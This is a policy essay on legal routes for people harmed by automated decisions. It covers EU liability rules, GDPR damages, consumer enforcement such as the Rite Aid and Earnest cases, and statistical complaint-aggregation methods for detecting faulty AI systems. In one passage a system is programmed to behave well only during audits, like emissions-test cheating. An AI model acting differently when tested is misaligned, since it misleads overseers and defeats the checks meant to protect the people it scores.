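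These rules would greatly strengthen the rejected job applicant's case if they covered his loss, but they cover only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The directive's preamble excludes pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination as grounds for a claim on their own. These are the main harms people suffer from decisions about jobs, tenancies, loans and accounts.

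Chatbot advice is a harder case. The directive covers illness caused by following a chatbot's mistaken advice on medication. But under its preamble, information is not a product, so a court will have to decide whether the harm came from the software or from the content it produced.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, covered fault-based claims and would have suited the job applicant better, because it left national law to decide which losses count. Courts could have ordered developers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presumed that those who refused had breached the duty in question. If the claimant established a breach, the court could have presumed that it influenced the system's output.

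The Commission dropped the proposal in its 2025 work programme, and business groups welcomed the decision. They argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were already sufficient, and that more rules would add costs before anyone knew how the AI Act worked in practice. Axel Voss, the German MEP who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of taking a "Wild West" approach to AI liability. Without common rules, claimants have to rely on national law, and the 27 member states differ in what evidence a court can order a company to disclose.

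The critics seem to have the stronger argument about individual decisions. The product liability rules exclude most of the relevant losses, and the AI Act's duties on recruitment software will not start until December 2027. But the proposal would not have created a right to compensation where national law had none, so an applicant rejected by careless but lawful screening would still have lost their case.

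### Damages for misuse of personal data

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for material damage and for non-material damage such as distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that claimants must have suffered damage because of a breach of the GDPR, though the damage need not be serious.

A 2025 judgment concerned a message about a job applicant's salary expectations that an employee of the German bank Quirin Privatbank had sent to the wrong person. The Court held that negative feelings such as worry or annoyance can count as damage if the claimant proves that the breach caused them. Awards are usually small because they are meant to compensate, not punish.

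An applicant rejected by software without the required safeguards could sue on this basis for his distress at the breach, but to recover lost earnings he would again have to show that a lawful process would probably have got him the job. UK law also allows compensation for distress. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal confirmed that UK claimants do not have to reach a threshold of seriousness either, in a case about pension statements sent to police officers' old addresses.

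Small claims become worth a lawyer's time if thousands of people can bring them jointly, and Lloyd v Google (2021) largely prevents this in the UK. Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them through Apple's Safari browser. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not claim a uniform sum for everyone without showing what damage each person had suffered. He could have asked for a ruling that Google had broken the law, leaving the users to claim individually afterwards, but nobody would have funded that.

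Lloyd's case fell under the Data Protection Act 1998, so a claimant could argue that the current law is more generous, but the outlook is poor. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim on behalf of about 1.6 million people whose medical records a hospital trust had passed to Google, because their circumstances differed too much. The claim was for misuse of private information, which lawyers had hoped would avoid that problem. People can still sue as a group if each person signs up, but rejected job applicants would first have to find one another.

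### Letting people test the system

Each of these claims, except some under data protection law, requires the applicant to prove something that only the employer or developer can see. Trade secrecy makes that proof harder to obtain. Katyal argued in the 2019 law review article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that secrecy over proprietary algorithms was preventing civil rights law from working. She proposed impact statements and whistleblower protection as ways to get evidence out of companies.

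*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes giving the evidence directly to the affected person. Stewart argues that an explanation tells someone why a decision was made but does not let them check whether it was right. A woman told that she had too little credit history cannot know from that whether the lender assessed her file correctly or would have treated a similar applicant the same way.

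Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Claimants who obtained evidence about the system won or secured a substantial settlement in 101 of the 109 cases that had finished. Those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. The quality of the explanation claimants received made little difference, and all four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Lawyers turn away cases they cannot prove, so the weakest never reach court, and Stewart accepts that he has not shown that access to evidence causes success. He coded every case himself. He also counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the category partly measures how strong their case already was. His counts are sometimes inconsistent. The main text reports that public interest groups obtained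 evidence in every finished case, but an appendix lists four in which they, or similar organisations, did not.

Stewart's proposal does not depend on the figures. Within 30 days of a rejection, a person could ask to use a test version of the system that made the decision. They could change their own details up to 50 times and see how the score changed, without seeing the model's internal workings. In his example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 against a pass mark of 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, even if it said that a human had made the final decision.

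A similar test helped to expose iTutorGroup. An applicant whom its software had rejected applied again, changing only the date of birth to a later one, and was offered an interview. The EEOC took up the case, and the company paid $365,000 to settle it in 2023. But that rule was simple enough for the applicant to guess. A model that relies on a combination of postcode, hobbies and career gaps could treat an ethnic group unfairly in a way that no applicant could reveal by changing one detail.

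Cost is a common objection. Stewart estimates it from disputes over US credit files. About 4% of consumers raise a dispute each year, and each dispute costs $5 to $10. If 4% of 9,900 rejected applicants asked for a test, the employer would handle 396 requests for less than $4,000. This estimate is probably too low, because checking one entry in a file is easier than keeping a working copy of every version of a model and judging whether a change in score was justified. Stewart concedes that many people would need help from testers paid for by taxpayers.

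Companies also worry about exposing their trade secrets. The tests would reveal only scores, and the limit of 50 changes is meant to stop anyone from working out the whole model. But the limit applies to each person, so a coaching company could pool results from hundreds of applicants to learn how to beat the software. Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights not to be "hoodwinked" by arguments about commercial secrecy, since courts routinely deal with confidential material in separate hearings. That approach works better in litigation, where a judge controls who sees the evidence, than for a self-service test.

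A company could also program its system to behave well only during tests. Stewart compares this to cheating in car emissions tests and suggests unannounced audits by public agencies, in which case civil liability would still need a regulator.

### Reversing the burden of proof

Some reformers would go further and make the organisation prove that its decision was lawful once a person shows that software was involved and that they lost out. They argue that the organisation has the records and would keep better ones if it lost cases without them. Data protection law already does something similar in places. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that an organisation whose data was stolen must prove that its security was adequate.

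A full reversal would be hard on employers that had done nothing wrong. Nearly all of the 9,900 rejected applicants could make the employer defend itself at little risk, and settling would often cost the employer less than winning. Small employers would struggle most, because they depend on whatever documents the developer gives them. If the rule applied only to software, some employers would go back to human recruiters, whose prejudices are harder to test.

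Under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, courts would have presumed a breach of duty when a company refused to disclose relevant evidence. This seems a better compromise because it penalises secrecy and poor record-keeping without treating every rejection as suspect. In discrimination claims, it would address the weakness exposed in Efobi, and it would matter most if it also covered bias tests that companies ran through their lawyers.

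Neither reform would give the applicant a claim he does not already have. If he used Stewart's test to resubmit his CV in a simpler format and his score doubled, he would have strong evidence that the software had misread it. An ombudsman could then tell the employer to reconsider him, but a court would first need to find that the employer had broken a legal duty. A careless rejection usually breaks none unless it discriminates or breaches data protection law.

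## The case for consumer law and enforcement on behalf of groups

A rejected job applicant who sues in negligence usually loses because nobody owed him a duty of care. Consumer law avoids that obstacle for people who count as consumers, because it requires nearly every business to deal fairly with the public. It needs no new institution or definition of AI, and it covers pharmacies, letting agents and social networks.

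Consumer law also requires less proof. A regulator does not have to show why a model scored someone badly if it can show that the company misled customers or exposed them to harm without taking basic precautions. A public body can act for everyone affected, including people who never noticed the fault, so thousands of small losses can together justify one case.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

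The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The unfairness test does not require a false statement or a contract between the company and the person it harmed.

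In December 2023 the FTC brought an unfairness case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. The FTC's summary for businesses describes how it alleged the system worked:

1. Employees added photos of people they suspected of crimes to a watchlist. Many were poor stills from security cameras or pictures from employees' phones. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people.
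2. When the software matched a shopper's face to a photo, it sent an alert to employees' phones.
3. Most entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

In one five-day period Rite Aid's system produced more than 900 alerts for a single photo, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. An image that staff uploaded in the Bronx led to more than 1,000 alerts over several months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. The FTC could show that these matches were wrong without explaining the algorithm. It also presented evidence that Rite Aid had not asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, although the supplier expressly disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification, and that the company kept no proper record of false matches.

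Staff acting on these alerts followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of their families. CBS News reported that one employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, who was so upset that her mother missed work. The FTC said that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Shoppers could hardly avoid the system, because Rite Aid did not tell them about it and discouraged employees from mentioning it.

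Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal judge approved the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* in February 2024. The order barred the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. If it later used another biometric security system, it would have to test the system every year, notify people it added to a watchlist or acted against, and investigate every complaint. A shopper banned from a British store after a false match has no right to most of these protections.

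But the customers whom Rite Aid had already thrown out received no money. The FTC had sued under section 13(b) of the Act, and the Supreme Court held in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) that this section does not allow courts to order refunds. Rite Aid was also bankrupt, and without records of false matches it would have been hard to know whom to pay. Deleting the images protected people's privacy, but it may have removed evidence that a wrongly accused shopper could have used in a lawsuit. Such a lawsuit would have needed another legal basis, because only the FTC can enforce section 5. The duties to notify people and answer complaints had little effect, since Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

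The FTC can obtain money for consumers more easily when a company also breaks a more specific statute. In October 2023, TransUnion's tenant-screening business agreed to pay $15 million, including $11 million for consumers, to settle a case that the FTC and CFPB brought under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over inaccurate eviction records.

### Earnest and the state attorneys general

US states have their own laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and state attorneys general enforce them. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, settled with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that used models to decide who got a loan and at what price. Her office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), lists several complaints about those decisions.

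Earnest's model for refinancing loans used the default rate among former students of an applicant's university. The office alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants compared with white ones. Earnest also automatically refused anyone without at least a green card, before looking at their finances. Some adverse action notices were wrong because employees chose another reason from a drop-down menu when the real reason for a refusal was missing.

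The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, treats the failure to test the models for unequal results as an unfair or deceptive practice in its own right, partly because Earnest had advertised its technology and customers could reasonably expect the company to use it lawfully. A failure to test is easier to prove than discrimination against a particular applicant. The office could also require Earnest to hand over evidence, and the settlement cites internal chats that showed concern about underwriters misapplying manual adjustments. Earnest denied the allegations and said it had broken no law.

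Earnest dropped the default-rate variable and the immigration rule. It must test its lending models every year and keep the data behind each decision for four years, including the model's prediction and how the company used it. A future applicant who sues could ask for those records. Because the case rests directly on state law as well as on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, other states could probably bring similar cases even though the CFPB has decided to remove disparate impact from its own rules.

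Borrowers whom Earnest refused may have received nothing. Earnest paid the $2.5 million to the state, and the attorney general can spend it on payments to consumers or on any other lawful purpose. The announced terms do not include a review of past refusals. The settlement also came late, almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the default rate in refinancing in September 2017.

### The 2026 inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

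The FTC is using its consumer powers to investigate companies that build general AI models. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported on 15 October 2026 that the agency had confirmed its demands to the two companies, part of an inquiry it began that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is 50 pages long and requests documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

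At that stage the agency was gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law. But it can demand internal documents before suing, which gives it an advantage over private claimants. Derek Mobley's lawyers, for example, have spent years trying to get Workday's data and bias tests. The inquiry could help chatbot users if it shows that a company's safeguards fell short of its promises, but it does not cover how employers or landlords use AI to choose among applicants.

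### The CMA's first fines and refunds

Until April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had to go to court to enforce consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now lets it decide for itself that a firm has broken the law, fine the firm and order redress, as White & Case's *Hidden fees, real consequences* explains. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's worldwide turnover.

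The first three decisions came in 2026. Mondaq's *Hidden fees, heavy fines* describes the AA case, and Wiggin describes the other two. *StubHub stung for nearly £900k as the CMA cracks down* (Young, 2026) gives the number of StubHub customers due a refund.

| Business | Date | What it did | Fine | What customers received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA and BSM driving schools | 15 April | Showed a compulsory booking fee only at the checkout | £4.2 million | More than £760,000 in refunds |
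| Marks Electrical | 15 June | Added paid services to online baskets without express consent | £720,000 after a settlement discount | Redress, as the CMA ordered |
| StubHub UK | 23 June | Left compulsory fees out of ticket listings | £889,200 after a settlement discount | Refunds for more than 50,000 people |

Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations by mid-October, seven of them settled since April. Those seven were among eight that the CMA had opened only in November 2025, whereas the Dutch authority took six years to fine Uber. Between April and mid-October the CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress, or about £1 for every £5 in fines. In November 2026 it provisionally found that the ticket site viagogo may have broken the law on hidden fees (CMA, 2026).

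This is an impressive record for a new power, but none of the settled cases concerned an automated decision. They were about prices that customers could see for themselves, and each customer's loss was the hidden fee, so the CMA could work out what each person was owed. The current case closest to AI is an investigation the CMA opened in July into how Microsoft told subscribers about changes to Microsoft 365, including the addition of its Copilot assistant. The investigation does not concern any decision that Copilot makes.

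### AI agents and the Air Canada chatbot

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the CMA tells businesses that they are as responsible for what an AI agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It advises them to train and test the agent, have a person check its work regularly, and correct mistakes quickly.

In one of the CMA's examples, a shop's automated agent handles refund requests but sometimes wrongly refuses them because it fails to apply the shop's own extended returns policy. Consumer law deals with this well because the customer already has a right to the refund, the shop cannot blame its supplier, and anyone can check the decision against the policy without knowing how the agent works.

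Agents that act for the consumer raise the harder question of who pays when the agent makes a mistake. When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of discussions. The CMA did not specify the changes, but it said that terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. This could matter to users of general chatbots, whose terms often tell them not to rely on the answers, because under UK law an unfair term does not bind a consumer. The CMA intervened before most people had used the product, although it has no power to approve or refuse an agent in advance.

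Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice shows that a customer can sometimes win without a regulator's help. After his grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. But its answer linked to a page saying that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and offered him a C$200 voucher.

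Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims mostly online. In February 2024 the tribunal held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded him C$812, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

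His claim was for negligent misrepresentation rather than under a consumer statute, but he won for reasons that also make consumer cases easy. He had a screenshot of the false statement, the airline's own policy showed that it was false, and his loss was the difference between two fares. The tribunal did not need to know how the chatbot worked. A tenant rejected because of a score has no comparable evidence.

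### Representative actions in the EU

EU consumer law rests largely on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which bans misleading and aggressive practices and conduct that falls short of professional diligence. Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by such practices access to remedies, including compensation and the right to end the contract.

The Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, adds a way to enforce these rights for many people at once. A consumer organisation or public body approved by a member state, known as a qualified entity, brings the case on consumers' behalf (European Commission, *Representative actions directive*). It can ask a court to stop a practice and, according to the directive's recitals (EUR-Lex), to order compensation, repair or a price reduction. The directive covers breaches of a long list of EU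 laws, which now includes the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

In 2022, in a case against Meta, the Court of Justice ruled that German consumer organisations could sue over GDPR breaches without a mandate from any individual. A consumer group could therefore sue over a lender's breach of the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But the law blog Transformative Private Law points out that the GDPR requires a mandate for compensation claims. The group could get the practice stopped for everyone, but would have to sign people up before it could get them money.

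States also differ in how people join or leave a case. In Germany, people registered for an action can withdraw from a settlement within one month of its publication, according to *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a review by the European consumer federation BEUC. Registration suits customers who know that a company overcharged them, but not people who never learned that software had refused them.

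There seem to have been very few, if any, actions under the directive over automated decisions. The most important European group claim on the subject is against Uber over pay and the allocation of work, and covers about 241,000 drivers, Booth reports. It was brought under Dutch collective action law (TaxiPoint), which is not limited to consumers. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that the claim also accuses Uber of unlawfully training its algorithm on drivers' past data. Uber rejects the allegations.

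### People who are not consumers

The drivers could not have relied on the Representative Actions Directive because they work through Uber and do not buy from it. Transformative Private Law makes the same point about employees scored at work, students ranked for admission and welfare recipients flagged for fraud. The directive does not cover them or job applicants, even though the harm may look just like consumer harm. A benefits agency is also usually not a "trader", because the directive's definition (EUR-Lex, 2024) covers public bodies only when they act for business purposes.

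American consumer law is more flexible about workers. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay $61.7 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept some of its delivery drivers' tips, and the money went to the drivers. The FTC can also act against software companies that mislead their business customers. In December 2024 it took action against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias. A similar case against a supplier of recruitment software would help applicants indirectly, by making employers less likely to be misled into buying a tool.

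UK and EU law has a further limit, even for people who are plainly consumers. A practice is generally unfair only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying something or giving up a right to a refund. In most automated decisions, the company decides. A shop that throws out a customer after a false match has treated them badly but has not influenced their choice. The American unfairness test depends on injury instead, which is why it suited the Rite Aid case. In Britain, the same conduct would more naturally be a matter for the ICO.

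Banned platform users, borrowers and people looking for a flat through an agent are better placed, because they are usually consumers and the business must not mislead them about its terms or their rights. That duty would help a user whose platform promised a human appeal and never provided one, but it would do little for a prospective tenant whom an agent truthfully told that another applicant had scored higher.

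### Which cases regulators bring, and who gets paid

Nobody can make the FTC or the CMA take up a case. In 2019 the privacy group EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue, whose software analysed job applicants' faces in video interviews. The FTC never announced any action, and HireVue later dropped the facial analysis voluntarily. In the UK, approved consumer groups such as Which? can send the CMA a "super-complaint" about a market that seriously harms consumers. The CMA must publish a response within 90 days but does not have to investigate. The UK has no equivalent of the Representative Actions Directive, so if the CMA declines to act, a consumer group cannot simply step in and seek compensation for everyone affected.

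Enforcement priorities also change with governments. Under Lina Khan, the FTC treated untested facial recognition as unfair to the people it misidentified. In July 2026 the agency proposed to treat some efforts to alter an AI system's output as deceptive, even where a state law required them. Both positions rest on section 5, which is worded broadly enough to cover new technology quickly and also to support very different policies.

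Even a successful case may not lead to payment. Rite Aid's customers got nothing, while the CMA's pricing cases led to refunds because every customer had paid a fee that the CMA could order the firm to return. If a letting agent's software had wrongly rejected 500 prospective tenants, the CMA would first have to establish that the agent had broken consumer law. It would then have to work out which applicants would otherwise have got a flat and how much they had lost. A more useful order might require the agent to tell all 500 about the fault and consider them again for the next suitable flat. The 2024 Act allows for redress other than money, but the CMA has yet to use it in this way.

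## The case for using complaints to detect faulty systems

Before the CMA could order a letting agent to reconsider 500 wrongly rejected tenants, someone would have to find out that the agent's software was faulty. A tenant who sees only their own rejection is unlikely to notice the fault. But if 60 of the tenants complained to one body that recorded which product had scored them, it might notice that most of the 60 had recently moved from abroad.

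If a body collected complaints, they would serve as evidence about a system as well as requests for help. That body could then learn when a system is at fault, and even the finance sector has no good arrangement for who should learn this. An existing regulator, ombudsman, employer or charity could collect the complaints.

### Reports about one named system

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, call this approach aggregated individual reporting. Their definition has three parts:

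- People affected by a system report their own experiences of it.
- An administrator analyses the reports together, over time, to learn how the system behaves.
- Certain results lead the administrator to act.

Reports can reveal a fault only if they concern the same system, such as a particular chatbot or a model that several banks use to decide on loans. VAERS, the US reporting system for vaccines, is the closest existing example. Patients, health professionals and manufacturers report illnesses that follow a vaccination, and officials look for an illness that turns up unusually often after one vaccine. They can then order more research or warn the public. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for an AI system.

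Several existing projects resemble complaint-based detection. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions about harmful events involving any AI system, and the OECD's monitor gathers reports of such events from news headlines. One entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial recognition software. This is useful to know, but it concerns police conduct, and no number of such entries would show how often the software identifies the wrong person. Researchers can do little with the entries beyond counting them by type of harm.

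Schemes for disclosing flaws concern a named system. A company may pay a "bug bounty" to anyone who finds a fault, but it usually fixes each fault separately without looking for patterns across reports. It may also invite testers to attack a system, mostly before release. Rejected job applicants cannot take part in either, because they have no access to the screening tool and see only its decision about them.

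Detecting faulty systems requires analysing complaints as well as collecting them. The CFPB keeps a large database of the complaints it forwards to companies. Academics who analysed these complaints together had found worrying trends, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement or legislation that patterns in the database had prompted. The CFPB may have used the data in ways it did not publicise, but its process is designed to answer one person at a time.

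It also matters who runs the reporting scheme. A developer can correct its system within days, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 after users complained, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. A deployer can change how it uses the system. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a hospital group collects the corrections clinicians make to appointment notes written by software. If the software often makes mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, the group can warn its staff and tell the developer. A charity is more independent, but it sees only the reports, cannot change the system and may run out of money.

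A regulator would avoid most of these weaknesses. The ICO can already demand information from employers and developers, so it could obtain figures that a charity would have to guess.

### Testing after every report

Suppose applicants over 50 make up 20% of the people a tool screens but 40% of those who complain about it. With only ten complaints, that difference could easily be due to chance. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide when such a difference is not due to chance.

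Their method compares a group's share of the reports with its base share, which is the proportion of all people subject to the system who belong to that group. The administrator chooses a multiple, β (beta), that sets how far the share of reports must exceed the base share to cause concern. It then follows these steps:

1. List the groups to test. They can overlap and can combine features, such as women over 50.
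2. Add each new report to the count of every group that the person belongs to.
3. Compare each count with a threshold, which rises as reports accumulate.
4. Flag any group whose count reaches its threshold.

Dai and colleagues give three versions of the test. In the one they call the finite-sample Z-test, the threshold after *t* reports is:

β × base share × *t* + ½ × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ α))

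The part before the plus sign is the number of reports the group would have if its share were exactly β times its base share. The rest allows for chance variation. The error level, α (alpha), is the highest acceptable probability that the test will ever flag a group wrongly.

The margin has to be generous because the administrator checks after every report. An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data. If someone checked repeatedly and could stop whenever the result seemed striking, chance would eventually produce a false alarm. Testing many groups also makes false alarms more likely, since one group may stand out by luck. The formula accounts for this by dividing α equally among the groups, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With ten groups and an α of 0.1, each group's test has an error level of 0.01.

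The asymptotic version uses a smaller margin, so it is quicker, but its guarantee holds only when there are many reports. The betting-style version treats each report as a small bet against the idea that the group's share is acceptable, and flags the group when the winnings are large enough. It keeps the full guarantee and usually needs fewer reports than the finite-sample test.

### From complaints to harm

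A flagged group complains more than its size would suggest, but this doesn't prove that the system harms it more, because some people complain more readily than others. The relevant measure is the group's relative risk, which is its rate of harm divided by the rate for everyone subject to the system.

Bayes' rule connects the two. A group's share of reports divided by its base share equals the group's rate of reporting divided by everyone's rate of reporting. And a rate of reporting is a rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per harm. Putting these together gives:

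share of reports ÷ base share = relative risk × (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)

If the left-hand side is at least β and the expression in brackets is at most *b*, the relative risk must be at least β ÷ *b*. Suppose β is 1.75 and the administrator is confident that no group makes more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. The relative risk of a flagged group is then at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so the system harms its members at least 40% more often than average.

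The relative risk implied by the 1.75 depends on *b*, which the administrator cannot work out from the complaints. If the group made twice the average number of reports per harm, its relative risk would be 0.875, which is below average.

Dai and colleagues also show how to estimate the proportion of a group that the system harms, though this takes more guesswork. Suppose the test flags a group at a β of 1.5, its unharmed members complain at the same rate as the whole population, and its harmed members complain at twice that rate. Then the system must have harmed at least half the group.

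### How many complaints it takes

Applicants over 50 had a base share of 20% and made 40% of the complaints. If the administrator tests ten groups with a β of 1.5 and an α of 0.1, the test flags this group when its complaints reach 30% of the total, which is 1.5 times its base share, plus a margin. After 100 complaints the margin is about 21, so the group would need to have made at least 52 of them. The margin grows more slowly than the number of complaints, and after 486 complaints the threshold is 194.4, or 40% of the total. If complaints keep arriving in the same proportions, the test would therefore flag the group after about 490, though chance could make this happen earlier or later.

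The formula gives very different numbers when the assumptions change:

| Base share | Share of reports | β | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 1.5 | About 490 |
| 20% | 40% | 1.75 | About 2,015 |
| 20% | 35% | 1.5 | About 2,015 |
| 20% | 32% | 1.5 | About 13,100 |
| 5% | 10% | 1.5 | About 8,300 |

Halving the gap between the group's share of complaints and the level it has to exceed roughly quadruples the number of reports needed. Small groups are much harder to protect. A group with a base share of 5% that makes 10% of the complaints is as over-represented as the applicants over 50, but detecting the problem takes 17 times as many reports. Adding groups to the list has a much smaller effect, since testing 115 groups instead of ten would raise the first figure only to about 615.

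If a company rejected 9,900 people, about 5% of them would have to complain to produce 490 reports, and 13,100 reports would be impossible. The ICO would therefore need to pool complaints from every employer that uses the tool. The 550 complaints a month that it could miss by counting each employer separately might then be enough to trigger an alarm.

With a *b* of 1.25, an alarm at a β of 1.5 shows only that the relative risk is at least 1.2. To show that it is at least 1.4, the administrator would have to set β at 1.75 and wait for about 2,015 reports.

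The test also finds only differences between groups. If software misreads one CV in twenty at random, every group's share of complaints will match its base share, and the test will not flag the fault. But a group can be any set of people whom the administrator can count, such as those who submitted a two-column CV or listed a foreign qualification. The method could therefore catch some faults that are not discriminatory, if someone thought to list the affected group.

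### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on VAERS. Covid-19 vaccines sometimes caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mostly in young men. The researchers replayed the 2021 myocarditis reports in the order they arrived and tested 29 groups by age and sex, with β set at 2, 2.5 and 3. All three versions of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after between 34 and 111 reports. The alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April, before published studies identified young men as the group most at risk.

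Conditions were unusually favourable because the researchers knew which illness to look for and the difference between groups was very large. Doctors can also diagnose myocarditis, whereas a rejected applicant can only suspect a mistake. Even so, the researchers had to estimate the base shares, because the official figures gave vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for both together.

The mortgage test was closer to the decisions that lack a sector regulator. Journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in US loan approvals in 2019, even among applicants with similar finances. The researchers used records of about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders, and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to their income. They tested 115 groups by race, sex and age. Nobody had collected complaints, so the researchers simulated them under three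 assumptions about who would complain. The table gives the average number of reports before the betting-style test flagged its first group.

| β | Applicants with the healthiest finances complain most | Everyone refused complains | Applicants with the weakest finances complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

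The groups that the betting-style test flagged first were worse off, with average relative risks between 1.65 and 1.98. The finite-sample test was much slower. At a β of 1.8, with the healthiest applicants complaining most, it raised no alarm within 40,000 reports in any of 100 runs.

The asymptotic test was the fastest, but it produced a serious error. With β at 1.6 and the weakest applicants complaining most, it flagged a group whose average relative risk was only 1.05, after an average of 271 reports. Under that assumption, one group made 2.7 times the average number of reports per harm. The bound then guarantees a relative risk of only about 0.59 (1.6 ÷ 2.7), which is no evidence of extra harm.

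### What the method needs from the law

In the mortgage test, the researchers knew each group's share of applicants because US lenders must publish data on who applies. Most employers, landlords and platforms have no such duty. A regulator would need only the totals for each group, not individual files, but the deployer may never have asked applicants for their ethnicity or age. Complainants would also have to state their own group, which some will be reluctant to do.

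Each complaint must identify the system and its version. Rejected applicants rarely know either, though Colorado's new law will let them find out. The Financial Ombudsman Service has asked the FCA to set clear expectations for explaining how AI contributed to an outcome and for keeping records.

Better records will not solve the problem of frequent model updates. If a developer updates its model every month, each version may attract fewer than 490 complaints before the next one replaces it. Pooling complaints across versions would give larger numbers, but an administrator could then blame the current model for a fault that the developer has already fixed. The administrator could start with the pooled complaints and look at individual versions only after an alarm.

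Deployers need to pass complaints to whoever runs the analysis, who then needs to pass them to the developer. An employer that receives eleven complaints about a tool has little to analyse, and the developer, which could combine them with complaints from other deployers, may never hear of them. A simple rule would require deployers to forward a short record of each complaint, without the complainant's name.

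An alarm means that a group complains unusually often. That is a reason to investigate, but it falls well short of proof that anyone broke the law. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) could respond by demanding a technical report from the company. An alarm could change nothing unless somebody has a duty to respond. YouTube never said whether a Mozilla study built on users' reports had changed its recommendations.

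### Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of high-risk systems to monitor their products (Chapter IX, Article 72) and report serious harm (Article 73).

| | Article 72 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Report each serious incident to the authority |
| When | Continuously | Within 15 days of learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure |
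| Source of the information | Deployers and "other sources" | Whatever the developer or deployer becomes aware of |
| What follows | The developer checks that the system still complies with the Act | The developer investigates and corrects the fault; the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days |
| Role for complaints from affected people | None specified | None specified |

Article 72 comes closer to aggregated individual reporting, because it requires developers to analyse one system over time. A conscientious developer would include complaints in that analysis, but the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. Article 26 requires deployers to inform developers "where relevant", which leaves an employer to decide whether 30 complaints about rejected CVs are relevant.

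The Commission could settle this in its guidance on developers' monitoring plans, which is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for recruitment software begin. The guidance will include a template, which could include a field for the number of complaints by version and group. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template by February 2026, but the omnibus delayed the template and made it non-binding.

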